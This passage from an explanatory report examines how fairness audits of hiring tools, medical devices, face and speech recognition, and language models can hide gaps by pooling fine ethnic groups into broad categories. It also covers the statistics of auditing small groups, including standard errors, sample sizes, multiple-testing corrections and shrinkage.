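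The 116 audits are probably not typical of hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report estimated that more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because compliance reviews were inaccurate.

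### Federal categories in late 2026

Because Local Law 144 takes its categories from a federal form, finer federal categories could lead to finer hiring audits. The White House's budget office has revised the federal standard in that direction (OMB, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the new standard merges race and ethnicity into one question, adds a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and requires agencies to collect detailed categories by default. A form would therefore ask for an answer such as "Korean" as well as "Asian".

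Until an earlier revision in 1997, the federal standard had a single category for "Asian or Pacific Islander". That category would have hidden the heart-risk equation's opposite errors for the two groups in southern California.

The new category would move people out of "White", where the older standard places them. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates of 3.1 to 5.2 million Americans of Middle Eastern or North African origin in 2024, depending on whether researchers go by ancestry, race or other characteristics. A group of this size has little effect on the White average. Suppose 24 of the 797 White applicants in the city's example are Middle Eastern or North African. If the software rejected all 24, the White selection rate would be only 1.6 percentage points below the rate for the other White applicants. A separate category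 would reveal the problem, but an auditor could still omit the group's impact ratio because 24 applicants are less than 2 per cent of the total.

Federal agencies have been slow to adopt the new standard. OMB (2025) confirmed that it remained in effect but extended the deadlines, and OMB (2026) gave agencies, including the EEOC, another year to submit their plans, until March 28, 2027. The final deadline for new forms is September 28, 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. (The Congressional Research Service gives March 2029, which was the date before a six-month extension.)

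The standard may be dropped before then. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were considering not using the revised categories at all. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, the Census Bureau reversed its plans in May 2026 and announced that its large annual survey, the American Community Survey, would keep the 1997 categories.

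In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The proposal needs final approval to take effect. The EEOC argues that collecting race data from every large employer, without any specific complaint, may encourage discrimination and may violate the Constitution (EEOC, 2026). It would still request records when investigating a particular employer.

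The New York City rule defines a "category" as any EEO-1 category that a particular federal regulation requires employers to report. If the EEOC deletes that regulation, the definition will refer to a reporting requirement that no longer exists. The city could then write its own list of categories, which could be finer than the federal one.

So the 2024 revision has not changed what New York's auditors must report. Because the city's requirements are a minimum, an employer could still ask applicants for a detailed answer, and the auditor could publish results for both the broad and the detailed categories.

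### Medical devices

The documents that accompany commercial medical AI devices often contain no racial categories. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* cites a scoping review which found that fewer than 4 per cent of approved devices reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than 19 per cent reported on age subgroups, and fewer than 1 per cent on socioeconomic factors.

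If the same share applied to all 1,247 devices, fewer than 50 would come with any information on race. The true figure could differ, because 523 of the approvals came in the last 24 months of that period and the review may not cover them. A manufacturer could also provide information on race without an audit by race, for example by disclosing that 12 per cent of the test patients were Black but not how well the device worked for them.

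For most of these devices, the only published figure is an overall one, so coarse and granular groups can't be compared. An overall figure can hide gaps between Black and White patients as easily as gaps between Korean and Indian patients. Manufacturers may have run tests by race without publishing them, but hospitals can't use unpublished results to choose a device.

Academic tests of medical models more often include race, though usually in broad categories. The same paper's model for detecting enlarged hearts had nearly equal AUROCs for White, Black and Asian patients, at 0.85, 0.86 and 0.86. At the model's threshold, it caught 60 per cent of the cases among Black patients, 48 per cent among Asian patients and 43 per cent among White patients. It also raised more false alarms for Black patients (11 per cent) than for White patients (6 per cent). A higher rate of enlarged hearts among Black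 patients could produce this combination without any fault in the model.

The paper's breakdown by race has no row for Pacific Islanders. Yet when an algorithm sorted similar images into 15 groups, "Pacific Islander" was the only ethnic label significantly linked to any group. Accuracy in that group was 0.76, compared with 0.87 for all patients. The group also included many people with pacemakers, so ethnicity may have nothing to do with the errors. Measuring accuracy separately for Pacific Islander patients would be a sensible next test.

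### Face recognition

Official tests of face recognition sometimes have finer labels than hiring or medical audits, because immigration and border photographs often come with the person's country of birth. The software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Its false non-match rate, which corresponds to the FNR, is the share of same-person pairs that it fails to match. Its false match rate, which corresponds to the FPR, is the share of different-person pairs that it matches.

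Many face recognition studies have compared only two broad groups. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) summarises their results: at a fixed threshold, African Americans generally have a higher false match rate and Caucasians a higher false non-match rate. The finding on false non-matches is less secure, because one study the paper cites found more of them for Caucasians in good mugshots but more for African Americans in poorer images. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) gave mugshot accuracy only for Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

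NIST's much more detailed *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), published later the same year, used race labels for mugshots but sorted its other photographs by 24 countries of birth in seven regions. The researchers chose countries with relatively little long-distance immigration so that birthplace would be a reasonable stand-in for race. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. False matches were especially common for people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, but several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

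That exception matters for the argument by analogy because it suggests that the mix of faces in the training data causes some of the gap. Movva and colleagues found little sign that a shortage of training data explained the gaps in Boston, so performance could vary within broad groups in both fields but for different reasons. If a developer trained face software mainly on Chinese faces, it might work better for Chinese people than for Filipino people, and a single figure for "Asian" would hide the difference.

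A broad group's false match rate has a further weakness, because it involves pairs of people. If *q* is each granular group's share of the people, and pairs form at random, then

$$FMR = \sum_a \sum_b q_a \, q_b \, FMR(a,b)$$

where FMR(*a*,*b*) is the false match rate for one person from group *a* and one from group *b*. Suppose a broad group contains five equally large populations. The software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs from the same population but only 1 in 10,000 pairs from different ones. Four-fifths of the random pairs mix two populations, so the pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 3,600. The broad figure understates the rate within each population by a factor of 3.6, even though all five populations have exactly the same rate.

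The relevant false match rate depends on how the system is used. Someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one with a photograph of a similar-looking person, so an airport should care most about the rate for pairs of people from the same population. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) gives false match rates for pairs of people from different countries in one annex and for pairs with matching demographics in another.

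NIST also reports the false non-match rate for each of the 24 countries, separately by sex and for people under and over 45. A researcher could use these figures to run a test much like the one in Boston, comparing the spread among countries inside each region with the spread among the seven regions. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, so it is unknown whether face recognition varies more within regions than between them.

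NIST's current summary results are less detailed. *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's overall false non-match rate and its best and worst rates for any region of birth. If each region's rate pools the people from all its countries, the gap between the best and worst countries is at least as large as the gap between the best and worst regions. NIST also reports results by sex and region of birth in its tests of software that searches a large collection of faces.

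Gaps between countries can come from the photographs rather than the faces. NIST warns that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, and that poor lighting or a camera at the wrong height can create a demographic gap. If one country's photographs tend to be underexposed, the software will miss more matches for people born there, and better cameras would help them more than retraining the model. An American auditor can also learn little from results by birthplace about Korean Americans born in Los Angeles, whose photographs come from the same cameras as everyone else's.

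*Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (2021) sorted faces into 21 categories of facial features, such as skin type and eyelid shape. False match rates were highest for pairs involving the two darkest skin types or monolid eyes, which have no crease in the upper eyelid. Monolids are common in East Asia and rare in South Asia, so the American category "Asian" probably pools people with different false match rates on the software tested. The paper concludes that racial groupings can miss this variation, but it grouped faces by feature, so its results don't measure how much of the variation lies within each race.

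### Speech recognition

Auditors of speech recognition usually report the word error rate. They count the words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide the total by the number of words the person said. If someone says 100 words and the software gets 10 wrong, leaves out 4 and adds 2, the word error rate is 16 per cent.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), an American audit, compared two broad groups. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for White speakers, so in this case the broad categories revealed a large gap.

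Errors also varied within the Black group, rising with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech. The amount of dialect differed between the three communities where the Black speakers lived. The 35 per cent average therefore understates errors for speakers with the strongest dialect and overstates them for those with the weakest. However, the study was designed to explain the gap between Black and White speakers, and did not compare that gap with the spread inside each group.

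That comparison appears to be missing for speech recognition in general. Researchers test systems by accent, first language or country of birth, but those labels often cut across racial categories. Speakers of Caribbean English, for example, may be Black, Asian or White. To repeat the Boston test, an auditor would need recordings from people who had given both a broad and a specific ethnic label. Each specific group would also need enough speakers to distinguish a real group difference from the speech habits of a few individuals.

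A gap in word error rate is easier to interpret than a gap in a risk score's false negative rate, because base rates don't affect transcription. The gap could still reflect a noisy recording or a difficult topic, so the comparison is fairest when everyone reads the same passage into the same microphone.

National origin may also be the wrong way to divide speakers. For example, if half of the Korean Americans in a test grew up speaking English and have a word error rate of 8 per cent, and the other half learned it as adults and have a rate of 24 per cent, the group's average is 16 per cent. If Indian Americans also average 16 per cent, splitting "Asian" into Korean and Indian speakers would show no gap, even though the error rate for one half of the Korean group is three times that of the other. An auditor could find this gap by asking people when they learned English, without asking about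 ethnicity.

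## Language models, where the auditor assigns the group

In a counterfactual audit of a language model, the auditor writes a person's background into the prompt, then changes it and compares the answers. Every test case therefore has a group label, and describing a patient as "Korean" takes no more work than describing one as "Asian". Auditing a speech recogniser by group, by contrast, requires finding speakers and recording their backgrounds.

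Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested models on patients of four broad races and both sexes, and paid $14.68 for 37,440 answers from commercial services. Replacing "Asian" with five narrower groups would increase the identities from 8 to 16 and the cost to about $29. Coarse groups in these audits are therefore the auditor's choice, not the result of poor records. Larger gaps can stay hidden because the auditor tests few groups, or because the few names that stand for a group don't represent everyone in it.

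### Groups and names in current audits

Many audits compare only two races. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked fourteen models whether to invite applicants with Black- or White-sounding names to a phone interview, and only one favoured the White-sounding names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names to represent White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, eight groups that it adopted "by convention". OpenAI's 2024 study of ChatGPT used names to signal the same four races. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) reduced nationality to "US-born" and "immigrant", so immigrants from Canada and Somalia would count as one group.

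Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported results on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in the system cards they publish with new models. Its multiple-choice questions describe people from different groups and ask, for example, which of them stole something. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, ran six models on two sets of these questions, one about race and class and the other about race and gender. When the text contained the answer, the models were more accurate on the race and class questions if that answer fitted a stereotype. On the race and gender questions, five of the six were more accurate if it contradicted one. A single score averaged over both sets would partly hide these opposite patterns.

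The choice of names narrows the groups further. In the cases Young and Matthews wrote, the Asian patients are Wei Zhang, Mei Chen, Hiroshi Tanaka and Yuki Tanaka, so the results for "Asian" patients cover only Chinese and Japanese names. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), which tests Llama 2, uses two Japanese and two Vietnamese names to represent the "Asian" group. A name list in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) mixes East Asian surnames such as Wong with South Asian ones such as Chowdhury.

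The names used to represent "Black" vary just as much. Young and Matthews use African American names such as Jamal Washington, while the trust-game list is mostly West African and Haitian surnames such as Diallo, Mensah and Louissaint. If two such audits reached different results about how a model treats Black people, both could be right about the names they tested.

Auditors prefer names that strongly suggest one race, because a model can't react to an identity it doesn't detect. This leaves out people with less distinctive names. Many Filipino Americans have Spanish surnames, for example, so a name-based audit will rarely represent them as Asian.

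### How opposite effects can produce a null result

Suppose a model scores the same CV at 70 out of 100 with a White-sounding name, 74 with a Korean name and 66 with an Indian one. If the auditor uses equal numbers of Korean and Indian names, the Asian average is 70 and the audit finds no gap, even though Korean names score 8 points higher than Indian ones. The deviations cancel as they did for error rates, but here the weights come from the auditor's list of names instead of the population. A list with three Korean names for every Indian one would show an Asian advantage of 2 points, and a list with only Indian names would show a disadvantage of 4.

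The model may instead ignore names, in which case the null result is correct. The Asian average can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the results for each name. If the Korean and Indian names both score about 70, opposite effects aren't cancelling out in the average.

An auditor can also check how often the model's answer changes. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and the rate at which this happens is called the noise floor. Suppose a model recommends an applicant with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. If its answers are independent, then

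$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

The first bracket is the chance that answers under the two names differ. The second is the noise floor, averaged over the two names. The difference between the brackets is a square, so effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. But squaring also makes small effects hard to detect. If the model recommends 50 per cent of applicants with White-sounding names, 60 per cent with Korean names and 40 per cent with Indian names, each Asian name adds only 1 percentage point to the rate of changed answers.

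### The audit of pain treatment

Doctors in the United States give racial minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They first tested four small models on six acute pain cases they had written themselves, then 24 configurations of 17 models on 50 cases written by a clinician. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, though pronouns in the clinician's cases still showed the patient's sex. The researchers compared each identity with a White man on the same case.

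In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers. An audit based on those cases would have found no bias because the models were copying the rating instead of assessing the pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. On the clinician's cases, the data ruled out any difference in pain rating larger than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction, applied separately within each set of seven comparisons. In all six, the prompt stated the patient's race, and the model either gave a Black patient a higher pain rating than the White man or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

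One of the small models, Ministral 3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 16 per cent of pairs when it answered the same prompt twice, and in 19 per cent when the patient's name also changed. Across the larger panel, changing the identity typically added half a percentage point to the rate of changed answers. By the formula above, a difference of about 7 percentage points in the chance of a yes on each case would produce an increase that small, so the result doesn't rule out modest effects in opposite directions.

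The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the clinician's cases, 9 of 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid could have been larger than 10 points, as could 16 of the differences in how often it chose the high dose. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, so no other patient could have been offered one much more often.

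For pain ratings, the results by name give some evidence against masking. On the cases the researchers wrote, the average ratings for all 16 names fell within 0.24 points of one another in each of the four small models. The Chinese and Japanese names therefore can't have had large opposite effects on average. But those cases included no Korean, Indian or Vietnamese names, and the 0.24-point limit doesn't apply to decisions about opioids.

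The same breakdown explained an apparent bias in Gemma 3, which rated the pain of White men slightly lower than everyone else's. The other seven identities averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points more than Todd Walsh, the other White man. Had Greg Baker been the only reference name, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial difference. They did not formally test this gap, which is small enough to be chance.

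The choice of model affected the high-dose rate far more than the patient's identity did. The White man received the high dose in 6 per cent of answers from one model and 93 per cent from another. Running Gemma 3 with different software and numerical precision changed its high-dose rate by about 25 percentage points. An audit of one configuration is therefore poor evidence about another, even of the same model.

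Earlier audits more often found racial differences. *What's in a Name?* (2024) reports significant disparities in most of the situations it tested, which included negotiating the price of a car. But Young and Matthews also cite a newer audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), in which none of 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. Whether applicants were rated or ranked had effects as large as the demographic ones. Newer models may treat names more evenly, but the change is hard to measure because the audits used different tasks and methods.

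### Six groups at the library desk

Two audits of AI library assistants used more racial categories. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, and *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) tested three. Both audits sent the models typical library questions under names from six racial categories and both sexes, and trained classifiers to predict the sender's group from the wording of the reply.

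Neither audit found convincing evidence of a difference by race, and each found only a minor sex difference in one model. In the 2026 audit, that difference appeared in only one of two library settings and came from the greeting.

The null result is more informative for some groups than for others. In the 2026 audit, the researchers chose first names by sex without regard to race, so only the surname could signal race. Many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among White Americans, so an email from a "Black" patron might be signed "Emily Johnson". A model that treated Black people worse might not respond differently to that name. Wang is a much clearer cue, because 95 per cent of Americans with that surname are Asian. Hardly any surname would reliably signal the category "Two or More Races".

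This method has one advantage over a short list of hand-picked names. The researchers drew surnames according to how common they are, so the Asian names should roughly reflect the mix of Asian populations in the United States. However, the audit combined Asian people and Pacific Islanders into one group.

### Different cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare four cues that a user is Black or White: first names, explicit statements of race, earlier conversations and dialect. Three models answered questions about health, pay and the law. For each question, the researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with giving no cue. They then correlated the changes produced by different cues for the same race.

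| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| First names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| First names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| African American English and other cues | 0.49 |

The shifts from Black and White names were also correlated at about 0.99, so the models mostly reacted to having a name in the prompt, whatever race it was associated with. The correlation between name lists therefore doesn't show that any few names can represent a group.

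When the researchers asked the models to guess users' race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users from their first names only 9 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on the list. A null result from first names may therefore mean that the model didn't detect the identity, and it is weak evidence of how the model would treat someone whose race it knew.

The cues also led to contradictory conclusions about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the results favoured Black users under at least one cue and White users under another. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a racial difference in a different direction from the majority of cues 32 per cent of the time.

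The dialect results disagreed most often, but dialect changes the request itself as well as signalling race. OLMo 2, one of the three models, never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. The comparison also used standard English rather than a White dialect, so its results can't separate the effect of race from the effects of grammar and formality.

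The measured effects of race and gender also depend on the language of the prompt. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tests eleven models and finds that the average effect of race was about half as large in Mandarin as in English (0.055 against 0.109), while the effect of gender was about twice as large (0.154 against 0.079).

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each. For granular groups, adding a Korean name to an audit is easy, but it isn't enough. The auditor also needs to check that the model recognises the name as Korean, and to try other cues, such as a language listed on a CV or a stated country of birth.

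### Audits that test finer groups

The clearest example of masking comes from Singapore. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 CVs and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian applicant. They asked 18 models to compare each new version with the original CV, counting a win as 1 and a tie as half. The table gives the average scores as percentages and a pooled "Asian" figure that weights the three Asian groups equally.

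| Type of job | Chinese | Malay | Indian | "Asian" | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 59.2 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Mostly women | 63.8 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| Balanced | 64.8 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 60.8 |

For balanced jobs, an auditor who tested only "Asian" and "Caucasian" would find the pooled Asian figure 0.1 points below the Caucasian one and miss the 6.8-point gap between Chinese and Indian applicants. Weighting the Asian groups by their share of Singapore's population, which is about three-quarters Chinese, would raise the Asian figure to 63.4. That is 2.6 points above the Caucasian figure, even though Malay and Indian applicants did worse than Caucasian ones.

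It is less clear that the models were responding to ethnicity. Some versions of the Chinese man's CV mentioned a robotics club, which could suggest useful skills. The researchers therefore ran a second test with four models, in which the CVs differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often in all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a model might reasonably treat Mandarin as an advantage with customers in Singapore. Whatever the cause, pooling the three groups would hide the gap.

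"Indian" is itself a broad group. Tan and colleagues represented it with Tamil language and culture, and warn against applying the results to other Indians. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested for differences by caste instead. They used CVs for 14 jobs to compare surnames from India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames. They found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting across four models.

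Some individual pairs still differed sharply. One model scored a CV with two required qualifications removed at 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar", which has a protected surname, and at 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". For another job, a different model gave "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the researchers class as "reserved", 78 points and "Sneha Jha" 55.

The researchers picked these pairs after seeing the results, and 80 versions of a CV give 3,160 possible pairs. A few large gaps could therefore easily arise by chance, even though these pairs look like effects in opposite directions that cancel in the average. Repeating the test with new CVs and the same surnames would show whether the gaps persist.

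Earlier evidence on caste is mixed. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. They also cite a study by Rao and colleagues in which changing the names in Indian interview transcripts had no significant effect. According to Tan and colleagues, the Rao study also found that models were biased against Indian transcripts compared with British ones, and linked this bias to the language in the transcripts. An audit that changed only names would have missed it.

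Even a category as narrow as "Chinese" can hide a gap. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) describes a test in which models chose from lists of ten Taiwanese and ten Mainland Chinese names. Most models favoured the Taiwanese names, even when both groups had the same gender balance.

Language models can often recognise such fine distinctions. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) found that models could infer race from names in American voter files with up to 84.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 74.0 per cent for caste in Indian land records and 64.3 per cent for religious sect in Lebanese voter records. Models that can infer a person's identity might treat that person differently because of it, so these groups are worth testing. A similar comparison of African American, West African and Haitian names would be easy to run, but none of these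 audits includes one.

### Equal treatment and equal accuracy

A counterfactual audit tests whether a model treats people differently when only their apparent identity changes. It holds base rates and case mix fixed, which removes some of the main causes of the gaps in the Boston hospital. Any difference in treatment is therefore easier to interpret, but the audit can't show how accurately the model serves real users from each group.

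Suppose Vietnamese patients more often describe their symptoms in imperfect English, and a model misunderstands one in five of their messages but only one in twenty from other patients. If the model treats names equally, an auditor who signs the same fluent message with Vietnamese and English names would find no difference, even though the model serves Vietnamese patients badly.

A model can also treat every group equally poorly. In all 50 of the clinician's pain cases, the reference answer was a low dose of an opioid, and the models' answers matched it between 5 and 85 per cent of the time. Young and Matthews caution that a different answer isn't necessarily worse care. Because the reference answer is always the same, the cases also can't show whether a model withholds opioids when it should.

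Some counterfactual audits do measure accuracy. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers in which only the patient's identity changes. Twelve models had accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points across demographic groups. These gaps are direct evidence of errors that depend on identity, but the questions use the same wording and medical facts for every group, and both would differ among real patients.

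Other measures can miss differences in quality. Wang, Clark and Peña point out that library replies with indistinguishable wording may differ in accuracy or depth. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found that two models never refused to give career advice to any of eight identities, but GPT-4 gave younger men more hedged advice, a difference that an audit counting only refusals would have missed.

In medicine, identical answers may be less accurate. A model estimating diabetes risk, for example, might reasonably give Indian and Chinese patients different figures because their base rates differ. A counterfactual audit that required equal answers would count the difference as bias. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender.

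To measure accuracy for real users, an auditor would need their actual questions, a reliable judgement of each answer, and each user's own description of their ethnicity. The auditor cannot assign real users to groups, so the finer labels may again be missing.

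## Small groups and statistical noise

Finer groups contain fewer people, and an error rate based on a few people can be far from the true rate by chance. Splitting a broad group will therefore produce gaps even when the model works equally well for everyone in it. This is the strongest statistical objection to granular audits. An auditor who reports a gap between small groups has to show that chance is an unlikely explanation.

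### Gaps that chance produces

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured figure and the true one. If *n* people in a group have the outcome and the model misses a share *r* of them, the standard error of the FNR is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

Suppose eleven groups have the same true FNR, and each measured FNR has a standard error of 5 points. On average, noise alone will put the highest measured FNR about 16 points above the lowest. With four groups and the same standard error, the expected gap is about 10 points.

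These figures are close to those for the eleven Hispanic groups in the Boston study. If the model missed 30 per cent of critical outcomes in each group, and 6 per cent of visits had such an outcome, the standard errors would average about 5 points. The four coarse groups are much larger. Their standard errors would average about 1 point, so chance would put only about 2 points between the highest and the lowest. An auditor who compared the two gaps directly would find far more variation among the Hispanic groups even if there were none. (Movva and colleagues shrank the coarse groups to allow for this, but that check only partly solves the problem.)

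Cuban patients made the fewest visits of the eleven groups. Their 779 visits would include about 47 critical outcomes. If the model missed 17 of these, the FNR would be 36 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 22 to 50 per cent. For any FNR between 30 and 50 per cent, the interval extends 13 to 14 percentage points in each direction.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the 779 visits came from only 250 patients, according to Movva and colleagues. A model that misjudges a patient once may well do so again at the next visit. If the 47 outcomes came from 30 people, and the model always made the same decision about the same person, the interval would extend at least 17 points each way. An auditor can account for repeat visits by resampling whole patients instead of single visits.

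The usual interval fails in very small groups. If a model misses none of eight patients, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the FNR were certainly 0 per cent. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) switch to a Bayesian interval when any of the counts in a comparison is below 30. This method initially assumes that every rate is equally plausible, then updates on the data. For the same eight patients, it gives an interval from about 0 to 34 per cent.

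### How many people an audit needs

To compare two groups with true rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, an auditor needs roughly this many people with the outcome in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\,]}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. For FNRs of 20 and 30 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people with the outcome per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If the group with the 20 per cent rate is so large that its rate is almost exactly known, the smaller group needs only about 165.

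The number of visits this requires depends on how common the outcome is. The last column below is based on the assumptions that every Boston group had the average outcome rate and that each visit was by a different person.

| Outcome | Share of visits | Visits needed per group | Groups with enough visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 45% | 650 | 26 of 26 |
| Critical outcome | 6% | 4,800 | 10 of 26 |
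| Return within 72 hours | 3% | 9,700 | 3 of 26 |

So the Boston data could reveal a 10-point gap in missed admissions between any two groups, but could reveal a gap of that size in return visits only among the three largest groups.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a group's results must be for a test at the 5 per cent level to show that a model disadvantages the group. If the model rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten. If it rejects 90 per cent of all applicants, the smallest group that can show a disadvantage has 35 members, and the model must reject all of them.

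### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests many groups will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. If there had been no real differences in Boston, about 16 of the 312 comparisons would still have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, each comparison needed a p-value below 0.05/312, or about 0.00016, which limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5 per cent.

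Correcting for multiple tests makes an audit miss more real gaps. With 290 people with the outcome in each group, an auditor who makes a single comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 30 per cent. After correction for 312 tests, the chance falls to about 17 per cent, and restoring it to 80 per cent would take about 790 people per group. An auditor who chose four comparisons in advance would need about 410 per group for the same 80 per cent chance.

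The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/312, the second with twice that, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one that passes. If the hundredth result is the last to pass, its p-value can be as high as 0.016. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. That is a reasonable standard for a hospital deciding which groups to investigate, but a regulator about to withdraw a product might want the stricter one.

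### Subtracting noise from the spread

Correcting p-values doesn't correct the size of a gap. If an audit summarises its results as a standard deviation across groups, that figure includes real differences and sampling noise. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* removes the noise by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance:

$$\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \text{average } SE^2\right)$$

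Here *s* is the observed standard deviation and *τ* is the estimate of the true one. If the FNRs of eleven groups have a standard deviation of 6 points and standard errors of 5, then τ² is 36 − 25 = 11, and τ is about 3.3 points, a little over half the observed 6.

The corrected figure is uncertain. With eleven identical groups and standard errors of 5 points, chance would produce a spread of 6 points or more about 16 per cent of the time. The data in this example are compatible with a true standard deviation from 0 to about 9 points.

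Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate such a range, can make the problem worse. An analyst draws new samples at random from the existing data and recalculates the result each time. The original sample contains noise and the redrawing adds more, so subtracting the noise once is not enough. In one set of simulations, 100 groups of about 50 people had identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. Bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained zero, even after the researchers subtracted the noise once. When they also subtracted the noise from redrawing, more than 99 per cent of the intervals contained zero.

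They then tested an income model on American census data, with five racial groups and eight age groups. Without correction, the model's true positive rate (1 − FNR) appeared to vary by race and age. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the apparent differences could have been due to chance.

### Shrinking estimates towards the broad group

An auditor may also want the best estimate for one particular group. If a small group's FNR is far above that of its coarse group, part of the difference is probably noise. Shrinkage moves the estimate back towards the coarse rate, and moves it further when the group is smaller. In a simple version,

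$$\text{estimate} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}\,(r-m)$$

where *r* is the group's measured rate and *m* is the coarse rate. Take *m* as 30 per cent and τ² as 11, and suppose that both Cuban and Puerto Rican patients have a measured FNR of 45 per cent. Puerto Rican patients made 13,913 visits, so their standard error is about 1.6 points and their estimate falls only to 42 per cent. The standard error for Cuban patients is about 6.7 points, and their estimate falls to 33 per cent.

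Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate, although it can look like a way of explaining away bad results. If an auditor used the Hispanic rate for Cuban patients, the error would be roughly the true difference between the two groups. The rate measured from Cuban patients alone is typically off by about 6.7 points, so the Hispanic rate is the better guess unless the true difference is larger than that. Shrinkage produces an estimate between the two rates, based on how much the groups seem to vary.

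### Structured regression across subgroups

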